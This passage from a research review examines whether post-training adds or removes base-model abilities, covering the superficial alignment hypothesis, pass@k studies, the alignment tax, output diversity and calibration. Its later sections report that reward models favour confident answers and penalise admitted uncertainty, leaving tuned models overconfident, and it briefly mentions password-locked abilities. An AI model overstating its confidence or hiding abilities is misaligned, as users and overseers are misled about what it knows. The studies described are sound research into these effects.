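Most of their experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before developers mix in instructions and worked reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. If that program worked by prompting, as most of the shortest ones did, its script took up all but 654 bits, leaving about 80 bytes for the prompt's text. That is too little to teach arithmetic, so the model could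 already do the sums and the program only had to get it to do them.

A larger program, of 151 kilobytes, raised the score only a little further, to 78.4%, and the largest programs did not improve much on that. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

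Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys checkable instructions such as "do not use commas". To reach its best score, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. The pretrained 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits, or over 6 gigabytes, on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. Post-training therefore cut the necessary length by a factor of roughly 500 to 5 million, depending on the model and test.

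A cut of this kind fits the steering view well, because the pretrained model already had the ability and post-training made it easier to reach. But post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. None of the programs the researchers tried on the pretrained model closed those gaps, so either a better program exists or post-training added some competence.

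Both models' post-training mix included training data for both tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, since a model that has practised on GSM8K problems will need less help with them. To check this, they added translation and a test of logical inference. Their comparison also covers the whole of post-training, so it gives no separate figure for approval-based fine-tuning.

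### Two objections to the superficial view

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the idea that a handful of examples is enough. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples in maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy grew in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b was fitted to each case. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew.

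They also trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the other copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers to the same problems, preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the more accurate copy's 0.24%. On the multi-step questions, it did favour the more accurate copy. Still, the maths result undermines any argument that two models have equal ability because judges like their answers equally, and both LIMA and URIAL rely largely on that argument.

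In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on 100 news events from after the model's original training data ended. The base model then correctly answered 37% of two-step questions about the events, while a copy that had first practised multi-step questions about older facts answered 55%. The practice made the model better at using the new facts, even though it contained none of them.

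Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis needs a target score. Reaching a higher score may take more information, so accuracy can keep rising with more examples even if a small program achieves most of the improvement. This fairly answers the claim that slow improvement refutes the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because they set no limit on how long a "short" program may be. Zhou and colleagues originally made a stronger claim, that a model learns its capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, and the steady fall in reasoning errors does count against it. However, Raghavendra and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and left RLHF to future work.

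The other objection concerns where in the network the changes lie. A language model's output layer turns its last internal state into scores for the possible next tokens. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, reasoned that if tuning only restyles the text, changing this one layer should reproduce it. They froze the rest of the Llama 2 base model and trained the output layer to match the chat model's probabilities as closely as possible. The change removed all measured toxic and unsafe answers, as the full tuning had. It recovered 78% of the chat models' gain on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, but only 58% of their gain in maths. They ran the LIMA examples and the URIAL prompt on the same maths problems, and these are the percentages correct:

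| Llama 2 | Base | URIAL prompt | LIMA examples | New output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| 13 billion parameters | 6.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 | 32.4 |

With the smaller model, the URIAL prompt that brought GPT-4's grades close to the chat version's left nearly the whole gap in maths.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a single digit separates a right answer from a wrong one. Asked for the cost of a large order of pastries, the base model with the new output layer set out the correct steps but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694. Even when given the chat model's working, the base model ranked 8 as the most likely first digit of the total. A token-by-token comparison like Lin and colleagues' would count this as only one mismatch.

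Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the output layer is a poor place to look for a short program. When they adapted the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by changing its output layer, the programs were neither short nor accurate. The layer is big (about 131 million parameters in the smaller Llama 2), whereas a prompt of a few bytes affects every layer of the network. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a change to the last layer can bring out.

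This seems right as an account of what a base model can easily be brought to do. Chen and colleagues' result still shows that the chat models' gain in maths was more than a change in word choice at the end. Evidence from weights and activations can show more about where such changes happen. Chen and colleagues' result doesn't show that approval produced the gain, because Llama 2's chat version went through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF.

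### What verified rewards can teach

A larger dispute is over whether reinforcement learning with verified rewards can create reasoning skill. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to measure what a model can reach. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. Pass@k for a large k therefore comes nearer to measuring competence than pass@1, which is close to a measure of default behaviour.

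Across several model families, and in maths, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every k they plotted.

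*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that fine-tuning steers a model, at least for short training runs. It examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. But when training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The marking ignored poor formatting, which suggests that the model's reasoning improved somewhat.

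Other researchers have found clearer gains. ProRL, a project that trained for much longer, reported solutions that its base model could not reach even with heavy sampling. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled what a Llama model knew beforehand by teaching it 25 invented functions that transform strings of letters, with names that gave no clue to what they did. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems that applied two functions in a row. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions, which never appeared in that training, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on the model's own correct answers, never got above 2.6% on three functions.

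Extra samples did not let the untrained model catch up on the hard problems. On problems with five functions in a row, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. On easy problems the lead shrank with more samples, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiments used tasks that base models could already do given enough attempts, so the models did not need to learn new skills during training.

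Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further by checking every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time, then gave it problems too long to solve that way within its output limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The model had learned to merge several rules into one valid shortcut and reuse it on new problems. A similar pattern appeared when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

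These results are compatible. Reinforcement learning often makes existing solutions more frequent, but it can also combine skills into a procedure the model practically never used, if the model has the component skills and the reward requires combining them. Earlier training limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model whose supervised data showed only forward reasoning got better at forward reasoning but made essentially no progress on problems that required backward reasoning. The evidence for new procedures comes mainly from artificial tasks, because researchers can be sure what a model knew at the start only in such tasks.

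None of this shows what approval does, because a person may accept a wrong answer that looks good, whereas a checker would reject it. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain their result by the algorithm, which compares attempts at the same problem and strengthens whatever is more common in successes than in failures. Invalid shortcuts mostly disappeared because they were more common in failures. If success meant approval, the algorithm would strengthen invalid shortcuts that judges tended to miss and weaken honest expressions of doubt that they disliked.

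Approval-based training also differs from the training in these experiments. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the model has little chance to discover a procedure that none of the answers contains. RLHF does sample new answers, but its KL penalty and the limits of its reward model usually keep them close to what the original model would produce. Yue and colleagues left out the penalty in their training runs. Their results therefore can't establish that approval changes a model only slightly, nor can the string and rewriting experiments establish that approval builds skills. The string and rewriting experiments do refute one argument for the steering view, that a model learning from its own samples can never acquire anything new.

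A matching experiment on approval would replace the checker with human judges. Researchers would sample many wrong answers from the model before preference tuning, show the judges the most convincing ones, and test whether the judges accept these as often as they accept the tuned model's wrong answers.

### What tuning may have taken away

Drawing a tuned model's good behaviour out of a base model shows that the base model was already capable of it, but not that the tuned model can still do everything the base model could. On a set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues found that the base model could solve nearly everything the trained model could, as the steering view predicts, but it could also solve some problems that the trained model no longer could. Making the trained model's sampling as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the loss.

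Lin and colleagues argued that tuning is superficial, but they also noticed possible side effects. Mistral's base model, given the URIAL prompt, correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta. The tuned version denied the change, though rewording the question might have produced the right name. Llama 2's chat version refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Only the refusal comes from a model trained on approval, because Mistral's tuning was supervised. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier findings that preference tuning itself lowers performance and helpfulness outside the domain of its training data.

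## Ability scores before and after preference tuning

The simplest way to check whether tuning adds or removes ability is to give a model the same test before and after. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, most of them written for people, and the RLHF-tuned version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's abilities.

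### GPT-4's exams, one by one

The average covers 28 exams, and most of them moved by far more than 0.3 points. Scores rose on 13 and fell on 15. Multiplying the published percentages by the number of questions gives the number of correct answers:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67 (67.0%) | 72 (72.0%) |
| SAT writing | 44 | 40 (90.9%) | 37 (84.1%) |
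| SAT maths | 58 | 53 (91.4%) | 50 (86.2%) |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 31 (51.7%) | 38 (63.3%) |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 27 (90.0%) | 23 (76.7%) |
| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 841 (77.9%) | 807 (74.7%) |

The drops of five and seven points on the two SAT papers come to three questions each. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The model wrote an explanation for each question, with some randomness in its wording, before giving a letter. OpenAI ran each final exam only once. The report also gives a second set of scores for the tuned model, apparently with image input switched on. Even on papers without images, these scores differ slightly from the first set, with 40 correct instead of 38 out of 55 in English literature and 95 instead of 96 out of 100 in psychology.

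The chemistry result is harder to dismiss. The score on a second chemistry exam, from the AP series, rose by eight questions out of 60, so there may have been a real gain in the subject. But among 28 exams, some pattern like this would probably appear by chance. The score on the medical exam, by far the longest, fell by 3.2 points, which is still just within the usual margin of error for two separate samples of that size.

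If every question counts equally, instead of every exam, the small gain becomes a small loss. The base model answered 2,604 of 3,338 questions correctly (78.0%), and the tuned model answered 2,597 (77.8%). With that many questions, a general change of more than about two points would probably have been visible. The comparison was also fair to the base model, because the prompt included worked examples in the right format. The result is therefore good evidence that post-training did not broadly damage or improve GPT-4's exam knowledge.

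The multiple-choice comparison does not show how tuning affects longer answers. OpenAI did not compare the base and tuned models on free-response questions, because its sampling method probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Multiple-choice scores also do not measure persuasiveness or confidence, and GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less closely after tuning.

### The alignment tax

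InstructGPT had shown clearer losses a year earlier. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their model worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, notably SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage; HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events; and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that comes with making a model do what its users want.

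Their remedy was to continue pretraining during the tuning. Each update combined the usual push towards higher reward with a push towards predicting ordinary pretraining text, which adds a term to the objective:

γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The coefficient γ sets the weight of the extra term. With the term added, the drops in score shrank on every benchmark. The model did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored below it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as they had without the term.

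Ouyang and colleagues also tried a larger KL penalty, but it worked less well, cutting the reward sharply and never fully restoring the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the prompts used in tuning, which came from OpenAI's customers, so it does little to prevent changes in how the model handles reading tests or translation. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material. The alignment tax is one side effect that the ideal formula for tuning leaves out.

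Some of the decline in scores may have come from a change in style. DROP, SQuAD and the translation test compare the model's words with a reference answer, so a wordier reply scores lower even if it is right. Pretraining updates would help either by preserving the ability or by keeping answers short, so their success doesn't show whether ability or style had changed.

Later models show smaller and less consistent losses of this kind. During preference tuning, the DROP score of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model fell from 77.2 to 74.1, while that of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 61.3 to 62.5.

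### Preference tuning on its own

Lambert and colleagues tested Tülu 3 on a range of skills immediately before and after preference tuning. These are their results, with the score after supervised fine-tuning first and the score after DPO second:

| Skill (benchmark) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
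| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 29.3 → 29.3 | 48.6 → 46.3 | 55.7 → 55.4 |
| Resisting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 → 56.1 | 55.7 → 67.9 | not given |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 69.7 → 68.7 | 82.6 → 84.8 | 88.0 → 88.8 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 → 84.3 | 91.1 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 81.4 → 78.6 | 87.3 → 88.4 | 93.3 → 93.9 |
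| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 87.7 → 85.5 |

Models of every size gained most on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model chooses between the tuned model's answer and a reference answer. This score is the closest to a measure of approval, so preference tuning should raise it. The average across all benchmarks rose by 4.1 points in the smallest model, 3.6 in the middle one and 2.2 in the largest. Without AlpacaEval 2, the gains were 2.6, 1.8 and 0.3 points. Almost all of the largest model's average improvement therefore came from answers that the judge liked better.

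The smaller models gained on knowledge and maths, and both resisted misconceptions much better. Safety scores fell at every size, but those tests largely measure whether a model refuses requests it should refuse, which is more a default behaviour than an ability. The drop in coding at 8 billion parameters may be due to the benchmark's use of pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model whose attempts have become more alike can score lower on this measure without having become worse at programming.

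Training with verified rewards came next in this recipe and changed the scores much less, moving nearly all of them by under two points. The two exceptions were in maths, where the smallest model gained 3.3 points on GSM8K and the large model's MATH score recovered.

Olmo 3, a later family from the same institute, shows bigger changes at both stages. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for the Instruct models, which answer without a long written chain of reasoning:

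| Benchmark | 7B: before DPO | After DPO | After verified rewards | 32B: before DPO | After DPO | After verified rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| BigBenchHard | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
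| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Most of these changes are too large to be noise. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the tests on 14 models and found that scores typically varied from run to run by about 0.2 points on MMLU, PopQA and MATH, 0.9 on IFEval and 1.2 on AlpacaEval.

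Much of the mathematical ability that DPO seems to have added on AIME was probably ability that the same network had shown before it was trained to answer directly. The Instruct models began as copies of the Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. After its own supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 69.6% on AIME 2024. Further supervised training for direct answers produced the Instruct model, which scored 6.7%, and DPO raised that to 23.5%.

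The PopQA results suggest the same thing. Recall of facts rose by about four or five points during DPO, then fell by three to seven during training with verified rewards. A change in how readily the model gives a definite answer would explain both shifts. The model is unlikely to have learned the facts at one stage and lost them at the next.

The Think models are harder for the steering view to explain. DPO raised their LiveCodeBench scores from 67.8 to 75.1 at 7 billion parameters and from 75.8 to 81.9 at 32 billion, though it lowered the smaller model's MATH score from 94.4 to 92.4. Ettinger and colleagues also measured pass@k on AIME for up to 32 attempts, and the DPO model stayed ahead of the supervised one throughout. If DPO had only made existing solutions more frequent, the gap should have closed as the attempts increased, as it did in Yue and colleagues' experiments with verified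 rewards. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that preference tuning extended what the model could reason about. But 32 attempts are few, since Yue and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds before the untrained model caught up.

The preference labels for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 did not come from people, so both tables are weak evidence about human approval. Olmo 3's Instruct pairs came from simple rules and a GPT judge. Where a rule selects the larger model's answer, DPO partly trains the smaller model to imitate a stronger one, which can add ability whether or not people would approve of the answers. Neither base model was scored on the same tests, so the tables would not show losses during supervised fine-tuning.

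The order of the training stages might also matter. Researchers could test this with Apertus 1.5, an open model that Laubrock studied, because it went through reinforcement learning before DPO and has a public checkpoint after every stage.

### Fewer kinds of answer

Accuracy scores can stay level while a model's answers become more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using reward models trained on human judgements. They compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions. To test each version on unfamiliar material, they gave the summarizers news articles and the instruction-followers multi-step requests, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses.

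RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and its advantage tended to grow as the test inputs differed more from the training data. But when Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, the RLHF model's answers to the same prompt were much more alike in wording, meaning and logical content than the supervised model's. By some of these measures, its answers to different prompts were also more alike.

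Preference tuning is not the main cause of lost variety in every recipe. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models after each training stage on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. RL-Zero is a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

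| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Verified rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both of the usual recipes, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO did. The Think model learned from the written reasoning of only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this left DPO with little variety to remove. The Instruct model's supervised data came from more sources and left more variety, much of which DPO then removed.

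Losing some of the base model's variety was a benefit, because many of its varied answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with about 60% in maths and 83% on IFEval. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of problems at the first attempt and the Think model 93%, but with 16 attempts every model solved between 94% and 97%. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to the Think model's, because the Think model's answers were nearly all the same.

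The loss was larger in fiction. Among 16 stories written to one prompt, the base model produced the equivalent of about seven distinct stories, while the tuned models produced fewer than three. A judge model still preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. Preference tuning cannot penalize this sameness because it relies on judging answers one or two at a time, and no single story is repetitive.

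The amount of narrowing also depends on how developers apply the reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) modified standard RLHF and increased the variety of summaries from two small Llama models by about 18% and 14%.

Whether the narrowing is steering or reshaping depends on the task. Sampling only a base model's most likely tokens makes it repetitive without any training, so repetitive output is not a new ability. On grade-school maths, the tuned models still solved as many problems as the base model when they had 16 attempts. The narrowing there is steering, because it changed which answers came up most often but left the models able to reach a right one.

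For stories and contested opinions, a user might want variety from the model, and the evidence is less reassuring. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think models' written reasoning and recovered almost no variety. They also cite work in which a higher sampling temperature, which gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, failed to restore variety lost in training. They conclude that changes made at the time of use cannot fix the problem alone. Their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it didn't test the obvious prompt, a request for 16 stories that differ from one another.

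Retraining gives only weak evidence about whether the lost variety can be recovered. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, but it used about 2.2 million examples, far more than the few demonstrations that restored password-locked abilities. The training wasn't designed to restore variety, so a small set of deliberately varied examples might do better. Until someone tries both that and the direct request, the loss of range in open-ended writing remains a possible case of reshaping. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning accounts for more of that loss than preference tuning does.

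## Confidence and accuracy before and after tuning

A model that gives the same answer on nearly every attempt appears certain, but people can rely on that certainty only if the answer is usually right. Post-training left GPT-4's exam average almost unchanged but made its confidence a poorer match for its accuracy. Later studies found the same mismatch in many other models, but they disagree about how much of it comes from approval-based tuning. It also matters whether tuning removes the information about which answers are doubtful, or leaves it in the model but poorly reflected in the output.

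### Measuring calibration

The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the number in all the bins. For 100 answers in three bins, the sum might look like this:

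| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 30 | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 20 | 55% | 65% | 10 points | 2 points |

The total is 9.5 percentage points, or 0.095. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the third, and both gaps add to the error.

ECE means little without accuracy. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that gives each of four options a 25% chance on every question can have zero ECE, though it does no better than guessing. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE halves, even though it is still 100% confident in its wrong answers.

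Another measure, AUROC, depends only on how a model's answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness. A model that is 99% confident when right and 95% confident when wrong gets the highest possible score, 1, even though it is badly overconfident.

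Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. Suppose the question is when people first landed on the moon. If it is multiple choice, they can read the probability that the model assigns to the letter for 1969. They can also ask it as an open question 50 times and count how many answers give 1969, however they are worded. Or they can ask the model how sure it is and take the number or phrase it writes. The results can differ, and an ordinary user sees only what the model writes.

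### Before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is an early source on both base and tuned models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the finding that base models' calibration on multiple-choice questions can improve as they get larger. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites it for overconfidence after RLHF.

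The next year OpenAI published two plots for GPT-4, one from before post-training and one from after. Each plot groups the answer options on a subset of MMLU by the probability the model gave them, and shows how often the options in each group were correct. OpenAI called the base model "highly calibrated" and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The plots cover one model and don't separate the effects of the stages of post-training.

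Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on MMLU with six pairs of open models. They also separated the effect of training from that of the chat format, the markers that tell a tuned model which words are the user's and which are its own. Each tuned model answered once with a plain prompt, as the base model did, and once in its chat format. The errors here are in percentage points:

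| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned (plain prompt) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (plain prompt) | ECE, tuned (chat format) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.8% → 68.8% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% → 78.6% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% → 69.8% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% → 82.1% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% → 57.0% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
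| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% → 74.4% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1. The chat format added another 2.7 points of error, so it accounts for only a small part of the total increase. Tuning alone added between 2.2 points of error, for the larger Llama, and 32.2, for the smaller Gemma, and in every family the smaller model's error rose more. In its chat format, the smaller Gemma was right 58% of the time and had a calibration error of 42 points, about what it would have if it were certain of every answer.

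Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the tuned models questions with the same answer placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. Moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking about it therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

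A sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer than in its own, which is the opposite of this result. But the user in this experiment only presented the answer with the question and never claimed to believe it, so the result is weak evidence about how models treat people with opinions. The six pairs also can't show which stage of post-training caused the damage.

### Why text prediction calibrates a model

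Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models are calibrated. A model might give its top answer a probability of 70% on a large group of two-answer questions but be right only 60% of the time. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, would be 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673, and no other probability would give a lower one. Pretraining minimizes this kind of loss, so it should make such a simple improvement.

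The argument includes a proof that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this type would lower its loss. The rest is only partly proved, because it assumes that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn. A correction is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its answers to the question before it writes the first word.

A reward for correct answers does not push a model's confidence to match its accuracy. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model gives its preferred answer with probability q. If that answer is right on 60% of the questions and the alternative is right on the other 40%, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This rises until q reaches 1, so the best policy is to give the preferred answer every time. Nakkiran and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their theory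 gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or training on verified rewards, but does not rule it out.

To test the theory, the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling. They asked each model each question 50 times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such tests on trivia, factual and maths questions. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many of the tuned models were poorly calibrated, and these were typically overconfident.

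Base models were also poorly calibrated when the prompt made them reason step by step through maths problems. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was often right even though it made up only a weak plurality of the 50 attempts. The theory predicts poor calibration here, since a model can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. Anyone who compares a base model that answers immediately with a tuned model that reasons first may therefore mistake an effect of reasoning for an effect of tuning.

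Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version, both trained to predict text, were better calibrated than the version further trained with DPO, a preference-tuning method, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference tuning caused the miscalibration, though the comparison covers only one line of models.

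Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, had found almost the opposite. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning on instructions harmed calibration, and the harm grew as training went on or when the synthetic data was poorly distributed. Three epochs of RLHF afterwards made calibration no worse. Both results may be right, because the training methods and fine-tuning data differed. If supervised fine-tuning has already made a model overconfident, RLHF also has less calibration to damage. Together, the results rule out a simple rule that approval-based training always harms calibration and other fine-tuning does not.

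### How approval can reward certainty

Leng and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward model. They took answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a confidence score out of 10 to each. When two copies of an answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. Similarly, Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to correct answers that begin by admitting uncertainty.

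The effect on the trained models is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest when they write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning. In their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the error in stated confidence fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, and in their Mistral model most changes were under two points.

However, RLHF did not make the Llama model less confident. On grade-school maths with step-by-step reasoning, it raised the model's accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced its calibration error from 44 points to 26. These errors are close to the shares of wrong answers, 45% and 26%, so the model's stated confidence must have been near 100% on almost every question, both before and after RLHF.

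Two further training runs give a better test of the reward model's bias, because both included prompts that asked for a confidence score, which the reward could act on directly. One run used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a version retrained to prefer high scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. With direct answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the Llama model's calibration error was 22.2 points under the ordinary reward model and 12.1 under the retrained one. Accuracy was about 77% in both cases. On science questions, the calibration errors were 9.6 and 2.7 points, respectively.

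The runs differed only in the reward model, so a reward biased towards certainty evidently can make a model overstate its confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the correction raised the AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.56, so the model had mostly learned to state lower confidence and was hardly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which they call preference collapse. If people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, a model that matched them would choose A 60% of the time, but a tuned model may choose it almost always. The ideal formula for tuning shows how this can happen. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.41. If the two answers start out equally likely, the tuned model chooses A 60% of the time with an optimization strength of β = 1, and 98% of the time with β = 10.

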